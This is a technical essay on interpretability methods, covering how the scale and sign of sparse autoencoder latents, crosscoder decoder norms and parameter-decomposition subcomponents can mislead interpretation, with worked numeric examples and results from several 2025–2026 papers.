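Suppose latent A has an activation of 40 on some token and a decoder vector of length 0.1, while latent B has an activation of 6 and a decoder vector of length 2. A's contribution to the reconstruction has length 4 and B's has length 12, but sorting by activation ranks A first. An explainer who relies on that ranking would wrongly call A the dominant feature of this token, because the ranking ignores decoder length.

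The same problem affects steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a decoder vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A steering strength of 10 adds a vector of length 1 for latent A and one of length 20 for latent B. If steering with B clearly changes the behaviour and steering with A does not, the reason may simply be that the vector added for A was much shorter.

Unit-length decoder vectors solve this within one autoencoder, but strengths may still not transfer to another. Anthropic multiplies all the training vectors by one constant so that their average length is √n, where n is the number of coordinates. If n is 2,500 and the average length was 100, the constant is 0.5, and an activation of 10 in the autoencoder corresponds to a vector of length 20 in the model. In a layer where the average length was 50, the same activation corresponds to a vector of length 10.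 He et al. undo this scaling after training, so their autoencoders work in the model's units.

An experiment can also avoid the arbitrary scale by multiplying a latent's activation by a fixed factor. In a preliminary test on a four-layer model, Anthropic set individual latents' activations to zero or doubled them, then measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Either change moves the model's vector by the length of the latent's contribution, whatever the latent's scale. As controls, Anthropic made other changes of the same length. Changes along the latents' directions affected the predictions more than chance would explain. Changes of equal length can therefore have different effects, so zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ measures the length of a contribution but not its effect on the predictions.

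Comparisons within one latent are safer, because the scale cancels. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows a latent that responds to questions about the chatbot's own experiences. Its maximum activation is 57.1 on a question about when the chatbot was scared and 15.7 on a question about when people are scared. Rescaling the latent would leave the ratio of about 3.6 unchanged.

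### Decoder lengths as evidence of what fine-tuning added

Ratios of decoder lengths are also free of the arbitrary scale, but Minder and colleagues found that they can mislead for another reason. They studied crosscoders, sparse autoencoders that reconstruct the activations of two models at once. In this case the models were Gemma 2 2B and the chat version that Google made from it by further training. Each latent has one activation for both models but two decoder vectors, d_base and d_chat. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, compared the two lengths with

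Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)].

Rescaling a latent divides both vectors' lengths by the same factor c, so Δ does not change. Δ is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when the base model's vector has length zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if Δ is between 0.9 and 1, "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" if it is below 0.1. A chat-only label does not by itself show that chat training created the concept.

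The L1 penalty gives two reasons to doubt this reading. First, it penalizes the norms of both decoder vectors, so it can shrink the shorter one to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model. Without a penalty, Δ would be 0.83, outside the chat-only range. With λ = 2, each contribution shrinks by 1, leaving 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. Δ is then 1, and the latent appears exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

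They call the other problem Latent Decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one shared latent, or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active on the same inputs. The L1 penalty is the same either way. BatchTopK discourages the duplication because it limits how many latents can be active, and the pair counts as two. It also doesn't directly penalize the length of a decoder vector.

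To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues found the multiple of a latent's chat contribution that best explains the base model's activations, and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They then computed the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and its reconstruction error. If the concept appears in the base model's reconstruction, other latents are representing it, which indicates Latent Decoupling. If it appears in the reconstruction error, Complete Shrinkage has removed it from the reconstruction.

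They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of both models, with about 100 latents active at a time. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, considerably more than the BatchTopK crosscoder. The test required a ratio below 0.5 for the reconstruction and below 0.2 for the error. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed it, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed.

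A causal experiment supported this. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the chat contributions of selected latents and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compare the resulting predictions with the real chat model's. From each crosscoder they took 3,176 latents with high Δ and divided them into a higher and a lower half. For BatchTopK, the higher half closed 50 percent of the gap near the start of a response, and the lower half 6 percent. For L1, the higher half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes worse.

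The L1 crosscoder captured the difference between the models about as well as the BatchTopK crosscoder did. With all latents included, both closed about 78 percent of the gap near the start of a response and 59 percent over whole responses. Ranking the L1 latents by the new ratios instead of Δ also identified a half that worked nearly as well as BatchTopK's. The error was to treat a decoder length of zero as evidence that the base model lacked the concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even a latent that passes every test may represent an older concept that chat training merely attached to new inputs.

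### When a long input vector activates everything

An activation also depends on the length of the input vector. The dot product in the encoder is

wᵢ·x = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖x‖ cos(wᵢ, x),

where the cosine measures how closely the two directions agree. If one token's vector is twice as long as another's and points the same way, every latent's dot product doubles. Scaling the whole dataset by a constant, as Anthropic does, leaves this difference between tokens in place.

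Most modern language models largely ignore the length of a token's vector. Before each layer uses the vector, a step called RMSNorm divides it by its length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the lengths of random pairs of token vectors. Swapping the directions changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping the lengths, measured by KL divergence.

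They therefore replaced the encoder's dot product with

e^β ‖x‖^a cos(wᵢ, x),

where training chooses a and β, and x is measured from the decoder's offset. With a = 1 this is the usual dot product up to a common scale, and with a = 0 the length has no effect. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. A single a for all latents settled at about 0.26, so doubling the length of the input multiplies the score by only 1.2. When each latent had its own a, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Training started from a = 0, however, so these values don't show that it would have moved a down from 1. Fixing a at exactly 0 made training collapse, since the decoder needs some information about length to rebuild the vector.

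The new and the standard autoencoders reconstructed the activations about equally well, explaining roughly 77 percent of the variance. They differed in how well single latents matched known concepts. In sparse probing with only the best latent for each task, the average accuracy over eight datasets was 0.667 for the standard autoencoder and 0.813 for the version with a separate value of a for each latent.

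Most of the standard autoencoder's latents (55,789) had no close counterpart in the new one. The quarter of tokens with the longest vectors accounted for 86 percent of the times these latents were active. An explainer who collects the latents' strongest examples may be looking at tokens that have little in common except long vectors. Naihin and Stambler conclude that most of these latents detect vector length rather than content.

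Two of Naihin and Stambler's own results complicate that conclusion. A language model judged about 20 percent of latents interpretable in both kinds of autoencoder, so the unmatched latents may represent something that the eight datasets don't cover. And when they applied the cosine score to an already-trained standard autoencoder, its probing accuracy moved to match the new score. If the weights stayed the same, at least some of the missing concepts must already have been in the autoencoder, hidden by the way the encoder scored them.

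Gao and colleagues use a simpler method, scaling every input to length one before encoding it. Both approaches make an activation depend mainly on direction, which helps when the model discards length, but length sometimes matters. The standard autoencoder was 3.5 percentage points better at recognising sentiment. The new score also lost its advantage in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm, an older method that subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling. Naihin and Stambler suggest that some information about length survives in these models, but they have not tested this directly.

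## Sparse dictionaries that allow negative activations

Many concepts seem to come in opposed pairs, such as male and female or praise and criticism. Suppose a model represents such a pair by moving its activation vector in opposite directions along one line. A ReLU autoencoder then needs two latents, with write directions d and −d, while an autoencoder that allows negative activations needs only one.

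Nelson and colleagues argue for using a single latent for both d and −d. They write that storing both directions halves the dictionary's capacity, though this would be true only if every latent had an opposite. They also note that the classical theory of sparse dictionaries allows negative activations, and that its guarantees require directions with low absolute similarity, whereas d and −d have the highest absolute similarity possible. The case for two latents is that each can have its own label. If the concepts at the two ends are not really opposites, a shared latent joins unrelated concepts.

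### Non-negativity as a separate assumption

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that the standard activation functions combine a preference for sparsity with a separate ban on negative numbers. They start from sparse coding, which looks for the activations z that minimize

½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z),

where R is a penalty that favours sparse codes. The proximal gradient method solves this in repeated steps. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of one, it computes u = Dᵀ(x − b), then picks the z that minimizes

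½‖z − u‖² + λR(z).

If we replace Dᵀ and the constant term with learned encoder weights and biases, u becomes the vector of pre-activations in a sparse autoencoder. The second minimization becomes the activation function, whose form depends on R.

| What R penalizes or forbids | Resulting activation function |
|---|---|
| Sum of the activations; no negative values | ReLU, shifted by λ |
| Number of active latents; no negative values | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) |
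| More than k active latents; no negative values | TopK |
| More than k active latents | AbsTopK |

For JumpReLU, keeping a pre-activation u carries a penalty of λ, and setting it to zero carries a penalty of u²/2. With λ = 2, the penalty for a pre-activation of 3 is 2 if it is kept and 4.5 if it is set to zero, so JumpReLU keeps it. The penalties for −3 are the same, but JumpReLU sets it to zero because it doesn't allow negative activations. Without that constraint, both values would be kept.

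AbsTopK removes TopK's ban on negative activations and keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values. If the pre-activations are 3, −5, 1 and 2 and k is 2, TopK keeps 3 and 2, while AbsTopK keeps −5 and 3. The derivation proves that a sparse code can include negative activations, but whether language models represent opposed concepts as opposite directions along the same line is an empirical question.

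### The sign becomes arbitrary again

An AbsTopK latent has the pre-activation u = w·x + β, with read direction w and bias β. If we reverse w, β and the write direction d, the pre-activation becomes −u. Its absolute value stays the same, so AbsTopK selects the same latents as before, and the contribution is

(−u)(−d) = ud.

We can reverse the encoder and decoder directions of each latent separately, so its sign is arbitrary, as in PCA and ICA. The bias has to change sign too. If w·x = 3 and β = 1, the pre-activation is 4, and reversing both directions and the bias gives −4. Reversing only the two directions gives −3 + 1 = −2, which halves the latent's contribution and may drop it from the top k.

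Zhu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of negative activations with pairs of sentences that differ only in the word "man" or "woman". One latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman", but another training run could just as well produce the reverse. Either way, the opposite signs mean that the two words move the reconstruction in opposite directions along the same line. As with the ICA component for "After", the minus sign does not indicate absence or suppression.

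Steering depends on polarity in the same way. In one benchmark task, Zhu and colleagues try to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology by setting selected latents to a negative value whenever they are active. For a ReLU latent, this pushes the model away from the latent's concept. If an AbsTopK latent has negative activations on biology texts, the same edit can push the model towards biology. Zhu and colleagues do not describe orienting the latents first, but AbsTopK still scored best on this task in six of eight layers.

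### How AbsTopK performed

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, and compared them on seven probing and steering tasks. Their tables give six benchmark scores for each of eight layers. AbsTopK scored best in 40 of these 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. The scores have no error bars, and many margins are only 0.01 or 0.02.

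The advantage was more consistent in a test of removing spurious correlations. Researchers train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female, switch off the latents for gender, and measure how much of the possible improvement in accuracy this achieves. AbsTopK led in all eight layers, with an average score of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for JumpReLU and 0.19 for TopK. But *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) omits this test because a 2026 audit had questioned its reliability.

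Zhu and colleagues also compared AbsTopK with difference-in-means, a supervised method that needs labelled examples for every concept. It subtracts the average activation vector of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. They used both methods to steer two models towards safer behaviour, and measured safety with HarmBench and general knowledge with MMLU. In layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3, and difference-in-means raised it to 80.6. The knowledge score fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and 75.8 with difference-in-means. Difference-in-means scored slightly higher on safety in the other three layers, and AbsTopK scored at least as high on knowledge in all four. Overall, the two methods performed about equally well, with no gap larger than one point.

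The evidence on reconstruction is mixed. Zhu and colleagues report lower errors for AbsTopK than for TopK in most settings. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, found almost no difference between the two on language models when 50 latents were active. On Wikipedia text, for example, TopK explained 88.7 percent of the variance in Gemma 2 2B and AbsTopK 88.1 percent.

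Negative activations helped more when Hu and colleagues used thresholds instead of a fixed number of active latents. Their BiJumpReLU autoencoder, which has a threshold for each sign, explained 97.3 percent of the variance on the same text, compared with 94.9 percent for JumpReLU. It beat JumpReLU on all eight combinations of model and dataset. But a threshold does not fix the number of active latents, so some of the gain could come from BiJumpReLU using more of them.

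### A separate threshold and gain for each sign

Wieciech and colleagues also use two thresholds, but build them into a gated autoencoder. For a latent with write direction d, let

t = d·(x − b) and π = αt + β,

where α is positive. The latent is active on its positive side if π exceeds δ₊, active on its negative side if π is below −δ₋, and zero in between. Its activation is

ReLU(g₊t + m) on the positive side and −ReLU(−g₋t + m) on the negative side.

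Training can choose different thresholds, δ₊ and δ₋, and different gains, g₊ and g₋. The offset m is the same on both sides.

Using different thresholds and gains for the two sides does not determine which side is positive. If we reverse the signs of d and β and swap the two thresholds and the two gains, then t and π change sign, the latent becomes active on the opposite side, and its activation changes from a to −a. Its contribution is unchanged, since (−a)(−d) = ad.

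Suppose the positive threshold is 2, the negative threshold is 5 and π is 3. The latent is active because π is above the positive threshold. The reversal changes π to −3 and swaps the thresholds, so the negative threshold is now 2 and the latent stays active. If the negative threshold were still 5, the latent would switch off. Each setting belongs to one end of the latent, so it moves with that end when we swap the labels "positive" and "negative".

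The separate settings are also unnecessary. Wieciech and colleagues prove that a single threshold of (δ₊ + δ₋)/2 with a shifted bias has the same effect as two thresholds. When they also made the gains equal, the share of variance explained in one test was 0.7193, compared with 0.7169 for separate settings. They recommend the symmetric version as the default.

### Half the latents, similar reconstruction

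A two-sided latent needs only a few more parameters than a one-sided latent, while adding a second latent requires a whole new write direction. Wieciech and colleagues calculate that, for vectors of 2,048 entries, two-sided latents save parameters once about 0.3 percent of features belong to exactly opposed pairs.

Wieciech and colleagues tested the saving on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B at three places in a middle layer: the output of the MLP (the layer's block of neurons), the output of the attention mechanism, and the residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds its output). They compared a sign-aware autoencoder of 16,384 latents with ordinary gated autoencoders of 32,768 and 16,384 latents, each with about 64 latents active at a time. The table shows the sign-aware result minus the gated one. A dead latent is one that is never active, so a negative number in the dead-latent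 columns is an improvement.

| Model and place | Variance explained, against 32,768 latents | Dead latents, against 32,768 latents | Variance explained, against 16,384 latents | Dead latents, against 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | +0.016 | −73.5 points | +0.017 | −47.6 points |
| Pythia, attention | −0.008 | −34.9 points | −0.008 | −26.2 points |
| Pythia, residual stream | +0.0005 | −54.3 points | +0.0001 | −1.9 points |
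| SmolLM3, MLP | +0.022 | −82.0 points | +0.013 | −51.8 points |
| SmolLM3, attention | −0.007 | −62.2 points | −0.006 | −56.8 points |
| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.001 | −41.3 points | −0.002 | +10.2 points |

With half as many latents as the gated autoencoder, the sign-aware one reconstructed the activations about as well or slightly better. The comparison at equal width is a better test of negative activations, because a smaller dictionary often has fewer dead latents anyway. At equal width, negative activations clearly helped on the MLP outputs. On the attention outputs, they reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction slightly worse. They made little difference on Pythia's residual stream and were slightly harmful on SmolLM3's.

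At full width, the sign-aware autoencoder explained none of the variance in SmolLM3's residual stream, while every other design explained at least 99 percent. Wieciech and colleagues traced the failure to the point in training when the thresholds begin to change. Resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented it. The half-width run succeeded, but it had used these resets and the failed full-width run had not, so the difference is not evidence that smaller dictionaries are more stable.

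### Are the two ends opposites?

An autoencoder can save latents by representing two concepts with opposite signs of the same latent, even if the concepts are unrelated. Suppose two concepts never occur together, are equally common, and have directions of length one whose cosine is c, where c is zero or negative. Wieciech and colleagues show that representing both with the best single direction loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. Nothing is lost if the directions are opposite (c = −1), and half is lost if they are at right angles (c = 0). With a cosine of −0.6, the loss is 20 percent, which may be acceptable when latents are scarce. The calculation doesn't require the concepts to have opposite meanings.

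The man/woman latent is the only two-sided latent that Zhu and colleagues display. Their sentence pairs show that it distinguishes those two words, but they don't show what else activates it in either direction.

Wieciech and colleagues ran a larger, blinded audit of 150 latents, 25 from each of the six settings. For each latent, they collected 12 passages from the positive side and 12 from the negative side, and removed the activation values. Two language models independently described each set of passages and then classified the relationship between the two sets. Their classifications matched for 135 latents, and they labeled only 2 of these (1.5 percent) coherent opposites. One of those 2 contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plural ones.

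The judges called the two sides unrelated for 64 percent of the sign-aware latents and 59 percent of the AbsTopK latents. When Wieciech and colleagues paired sides from different latents at random, the judges called 65 percent of the pairs unrelated. For pairs of one-sided latents with nearly opposite write directions, the figure was 63 percent. Opposite directions therefore usually did not represent opposite concepts, either within one latent or across two.

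These figures probably exaggerate how often the sides are unrelated. When both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent, the judges recognised a relation only 75 percent of the time, and their agreement with each other was moderate. Both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable in only 36 percent of the sign-aware latents. But they identified all four clear opposites included as a check, so they would probably have found more opposites in the audit if these were common.

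Hand-picked examples can give a different impression. Wieciech and colleagues describe a Pythia latent with sentences about an education-reform group on one side and text about media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. They call it their motivating case, but the two topics are not opposites in any ordinary sense. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) gives a similar example from another kind of autoencoder, where one side of a latent's subspace responds to words like "world" and "global" and the other to "believe" and "think".

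The two ends have much more clearly opposite effects on the model's output. Wieciech and colleagues set the activations of 146 latents to values from strongly negative to strongly positive and recorded how the probability of each possible next token changed. They scored each latent by the negative of the correlation between the changes at the two extremes, so a score of 1 means exactly opposite effects. The average score was 0.83. Moving the same distance both ways along random directions gave scores between −0.35 and −0.49, because both moves disturbed the predictions in similar ways.

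Pairs of one-sided latents with nearly opposite write directions also had negative scores, from −0.38 to −0.71. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that such a pair does not work as a single axis. But if the two write directions were exactly opposite, raising one latent would be the same edit as raising a two-sided latent, and raising the other would be the same edit as lowering it. The low scores may therefore mean only that the matched directions were not close enough to opposite.

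A latent can thus respond to "world" at one end and "believe" at the other, while the two ends push the output in opposite directions. Labeling it "world versus believe" would imply a contrast in meaning that the passages don't support. Two-sided latents save space, but an explainer still has to examine and label each end separately, as Liu and Han did for ICA, and should call the ends opposite in meaning only if the passages support it. The same applies to the subcomponents of parameter decomposition.

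### Non-negative coefficients with signed directions

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, make the opposite choice. They record the activations of the neurons in an MLP layer on many tokens, arrange them in a matrix A, and approximate it as

A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a component, a sparse combination of neurons with positive or negative weights. Y holds each component's activation on each token. These activations cannot be negative, which fixes each component's overall sign but not its scale.

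Shafran and colleagues required Y to be non-negative because earlier work on images had found that non-negative factors encourage a decomposition into parts, such as eyes and noses, that add up to the whole. With this constraint, a larger number in Y always means more of the component, and readers never have to interpret a negative activation. They allow negative entries in Z because neuron activations can be negative.

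As with ReLU latents, a component's fixed polarity does not determine its effect on the output. Shafran and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with both a component's write direction f and its reverse −f, because some components may suppress the concept in their label. They generated eight texts for each sign at each of seven strengths, 112 in total, and scored the component by its best combination of strength and sign. By this measure, their components scored higher than those of sparse autoencoders in every layer tested and often matched or exceeded difference-in-means. But a component that suppresses its labelled concept can score as well as one that promotes it, so a high score does not confirm the direction of the effect.

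Shafran and colleagues found that the components for all seven days of the week share a group of neurons in GPT-2 Large, and that smaller groups each belong to only one day. Amplifying the shared group raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Wednesday raised the score for "Wednesday" by 2.5 and lowered those for the other six days by 2.7 to 4.3.

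Wednesday has six alternatives and no single opposite. A two-sided latent could represent Wednesday at one end and, say, Friday at the other, but this would leave out the other five days and make an arbitrary pairing look like a natural contrast. One-sided latents describe such a set more faithfully, though they use more of the dictionary.

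## Parameter decomposition: rank-one parts with no preferred sign

The methods described so far split a network's activations. Parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices that produce them, so each component is part of the computation rather than its result. Bushnaq and colleagues, a group led from the company Goodfire, call their version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It builds on two methods from 2025, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition and the more scalable Stochastic Parameter Decomposition.

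### How VPD learns what the model needs

VPD writes a weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where each UᵢVᵢᵀ is a subcomponent and Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce. Training keeps Δ small. Each subcomponent has rank one, which means that it reads a single number from the input and writes along a single direction. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so VPD can separate more mechanisms than the space has dimensions.

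Many different sums of subcomponents equal the same W. VPD chooses among them based on which subcomponents the model's predictions depend on for each input. The second network, which assigns the causal importances g, is a transformer that receives the activations entering all 24 matrices. To test these values, training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask between g and 1 and runs the model with the altered matrices. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 may have any strength from 0 to 1. The masking should barely change the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence.

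Another part of the loss sums gᵖ over all subcomponents, which pushes the importances towards zero. During training the exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4, so the sum gets closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. A subcomponent therefore keeps a high importance only if weakening it would damage the predictions.

VPD draws some masks at random and finds others through the adversarial search that gives the method its name, using gradient ascent to look for the combination that changes the predictions most. Suppose two subcomponents contribute (0, 6) and (0, −6) on the same input. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 6. A test that removes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once would not detect this effect, but VPD has to count both as important.

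The finished decomposition only partly passes its own test. A 20-step search changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, and a 320-step search changed them by 40.2. A causal importance of zero is therefore an estimate, and a long enough search can find combinations for which it is wrong.

### The symmetry of a single subcomponent

As in the earlier example with a factor of 10, a subcomponent's matrix stays the same if we multiply U by any non-zero number a and divide V by a:

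(aU)(V/a)ᵀ = UVᵀ.

The training loss depends on U and V only through this product. The change doesn't affect g either, because the second network computes g from the model's activations and doesn't take U or V as input. The loss is therefore the same for every value of a. Bushnaq and colleagues also set weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, to zero. Weight decay would tend to make U and V equally long, but the sign would still be free.

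The masks act on each subcomponent separately, which generally removes the freedom to mix them. If the model needs one subcomponent on some inputs and a second one on others, then after mixing it will usually need both on all of these inputs, which raises the importance penalty. Only the order, scale and sign of the subcomponents are arbitrary in every case, although separate training runs can still find different decompositions.

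With the length of the write direction included, the activation that Bushnaq and colleagues report is

‖U‖ (V·x).

Changing U to aU and V to V/a turns this into

‖aU‖ (V·x)/a = (|a|/a) ‖U‖ (V·x).

The fraction |a|/a is 1 if a is positive and −1 if a is negative, so only the sign remains arbitrary. The absolute value of the activation is the length of the contribution, just as zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ is in a sparse autoencoder. A subcomponent with an activation of −12 moves the matrix's output twice as far as one with an activation of 6.

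Causal importance has no sign because it measures only whether the model needs a subcomponent, regardless of the direction of its effect. In a ReLU autoencoder, the threshold that determines whether a latent is active also fixes the sign of its activation. VPD determines causal importance with a separate network, so a subcomponent can be fully important with an activation of 12 on one token and −12 on the next.

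### Two mechanisms in one subcomponent

This freedom lets a single subcomponent combine two mechanisms. In an invented example, one kind of text produces inputs along (1, 0) and another produces inputs along (0, 1). The first mechanism reads (1, 0) and writes a unit vector u. The second reads (0, 1) and writes −u. Their sum is

u(1, 0)ᵀ − u(0, 1)ᵀ = u(1, −1)ᵀ,

which is again a matrix of rank one. The merged subcomponent has an activation of 3 on the input (3, 0) and −3 on the input (0, 3). The two signs now mark two kinds of text that need have nothing to do with each other.

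The importance penalty is the same with or without the merger. If the model needs each mechanism at 50 positions, the penalty is 50 + 50 for two separate subcomponents and 100 for the merged one. VPD therefore adds a penalty proportional to n log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent that the model needs at n positions in a batch. This is about 666 for the merged subcomponent and 567 for the two separate ones, so splitting them lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of the problem in some decompositions, where subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations depending on the sign of the activation.

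Some two-sided subcomponents remain in the published decomposition. One belongs to a value matrix, which determines what information the model carries over from earlier tokens. Its label is "distinguishes function words (positive) and content words (negative)", where function words are grammatical words such as "the" and "of". The subcomponent is prominent, ranking among the five value subcomponents most closely aligned with each of the layer's six attention heads. Its label depends on the signs chosen for U and V, since reversing both vectors would make the label false without changing the subcomponent.

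### Signs in attention

An attention head lets the model draw information from earlier tokens. The query matrix turns the current token's vector x into a query, and the key matrix turns an earlier token's vector x′ into a key. The dot product of the two is the attention score, and the head draws more information from tokens with higher scores. Splitting both matrices into subcomponents splits the score into a sum over pairs, in which each pair contributes

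(V_Q·x)(U_Q·U_K)(V_K·x′).

Suppose the three factors are 5, −2 and −3, so the pair adds 30 to the score. Reversing the query subcomponent changes them to −5, 2 and −3, and the product is still 30. The middle factor can be −2 or 2 for the same pair, so its sign alone doesn't show whether the pair raises or lowers attention.

The formula also explains how a subcomponent can have a large activation and no causal importance. Query subcomponent 308 in layer 1 has large positive activations on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is causally important mostly in phrases such as "it is" and "there was", and usually not after "she" or "they". It interacts most strongly with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there". If neither word occurs earlier in the text, V_K·x′ is close to zero for both key subcomponents, and the large query activation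 adds almost nothing to the score.

Bushnaq and colleagues also study how a pair behaves independently of any particular text. They multiply U_Q·U_K by the lengths of V_Q and V_K, which cancels the arbitrary scales. Because the model rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, the dot product becomes U_Q·(RU_K), where R is the rotation for a given distance between the tokens.

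Rotation can produce a real change of sign. In a simplified case with a rotation of 30 degrees per token, a dot product of 2 at distance zero falls to 0 at a distance of three tokens and to −2 at six. Reversing a subcomponent's sign would flip the dot product's sign at every distance, so the contrast between near and distant tokens doesn't depend on the sign convention.

To decide which sign to report, Bushnaq and colleagues use one statistic from real text. For each subcomponent, they take the average of V·x over the tokens where it is causally important and keep only the sign of that average, s. The static interaction strength is then

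s_Q s_K ‖V_Q‖ ‖V_K‖ (U_Q·RU_K).

Reversing the query subcomponent changes both s_Q and U_Q, so the result stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the step as a slight cheat because it makes a measure of the weights depend on data.

The rule works well if a subcomponent almost always has the same sign when it is important, but it can fail if both signs are common. In the following examples, U_Q·U_K is 2, both read directions have length one, V_K·x′ is always 3 and there is no rotation. The query subcomponent is important on ten tokens.

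| V_Q·x on the ten tokens | Average | Static strength | Actual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on all ten | 5 | 2 | +30 on all ten |
| 5 on six, −5 on four | 1 | 2 | +30 on six, −30 on four |
| 2 on seven, −6 on three | −0.4 | −2 | +12 on seven, −36 on three |

In the second row, the positive strength gives the wrong direction for four tokens. In the third row, the strength is negative, although the pair raises the score on seven out of ten tokens. An average as close to zero as −0.4 could also change sign with a new sample of text.

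The average can also mislead because it includes tokens where the pair plays no part. Suppose a query subcomponent's value is 5 on 90 tokens, where it works with key A, and −5 on 10 tokens, where it works with key B. Its average is positive, so the rule gives the wrong sign for the pair with key B on all 10 tokens where that pair matters. The three-factor product for a particular text avoids this problem because it uses the actual values of V_Q·x and V_K·x′.

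Bushnaq and colleagues make the static strengths comparable across heads by subtracting each head's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean moves the zero point, so a strength of 1 becomes −1 in a head with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The pair still raises the score, but its strength is below that head's average.

Bushnaq and colleagues also checked one of their interpretations by removing subcomponents, which requires no choice of sign. Query subcomponent 316 is causally important on 96.7 percent of tokens and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8 percent, and the two interact most strongly at short distances. They inferred that the pair directs attention to the most recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been strong, while removing other query subcomponents made no visible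 difference.

### Attributions and edits

To follow a prediction through the whole model, Bushnaq and colleagues calculate how much each subcomponent influences later ones. The attribution from a source to a target is

(change in the target's activation per unit of the source's) × (source's activation) × (source's causal importance).

The attribution uses V·x as the activation, without the factor ‖U‖. Reversing the source's sign flips the signs of the first two factors, and these changes cancel. Reversing the target's sign flips only the first factor, so the sign of the attribution depends on the target's arbitrary sign.

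Suppose the target has an activation of −4 and the source's attribution to it is −2. The source strengthens the target by pushing an already negative activation further from zero, although the negative attribution might suggest suppression. If the target's sign is reversed, the activation becomes 4 and the attribution becomes 2, and the source still strengthens it. An explainer needs both numbers to tell whether one subcomponent strengthens or weakens another.

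When summarising attributions over a dataset, Bushnaq and colleagues also compute a version that uses the absolute value of the target's activation. In the example, this version gives 2 under either convention. A positive value always means that the source increases the size of the target's activation.

Attributions to an output token don't have this ambiguity, because a higher score always makes the token more likely. On the sentence "The princess lost her crown", one attention subcomponent in the last layer had the largest positive attribution to "her". Removing it changed the model's top prediction to "his", as its positive attribution would suggest.

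Editing the weights by hand also requires care with signs. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with the letter "o" for the mouth. They chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its write direction with

−α × (the unit vector that raises the score of "o").

The minus sign is needed because V·x is negative where the subcomponent is active. With V·x = −2 and α = 3, the new contribution is (−2) × (−3) = 6 units towards "o". Without the minus sign, the edit would push the model 6 units away from "o".

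The strength α also depends on the arbitrary scale of V. Making V ten times longer and the original U ten times shorter would leave the unedited model unchanged but give the same α ten times the effect. The edit raised the probability of "o", but small add-ons trained on 947 examples did better and had fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a favourable case.

### What the labelling model receives

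Bushnaq and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google language model, at medium reasoning effort to label the 10,000 subcomponents that were most often active. They left out rarer ones because those had too few examples for a reliable label. These 10,000 include nearly every subcomponent that stayed active after training.

Besides the passages and token tables, the prompt gives the subcomponent's matrix and layer and how often it is used. It instructs the model to rely mainly on causal importance and to treat a large activation with low causal importance as background. It also warns that only relative signs are meaningful, because negating both vectors leaves the matrix unchanged.

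The passages are sampled at random from those where the subcomponent is important, rather than chosen for the highest activations, so both signs can appear. The sample can still miss a rare sign. If 5 percent of a subcomponent's uses are negative, the chance that 30 sampled uses include no negative ones is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. The prompt also limits labels to eight words, and the label about function words and content words uses all eight.

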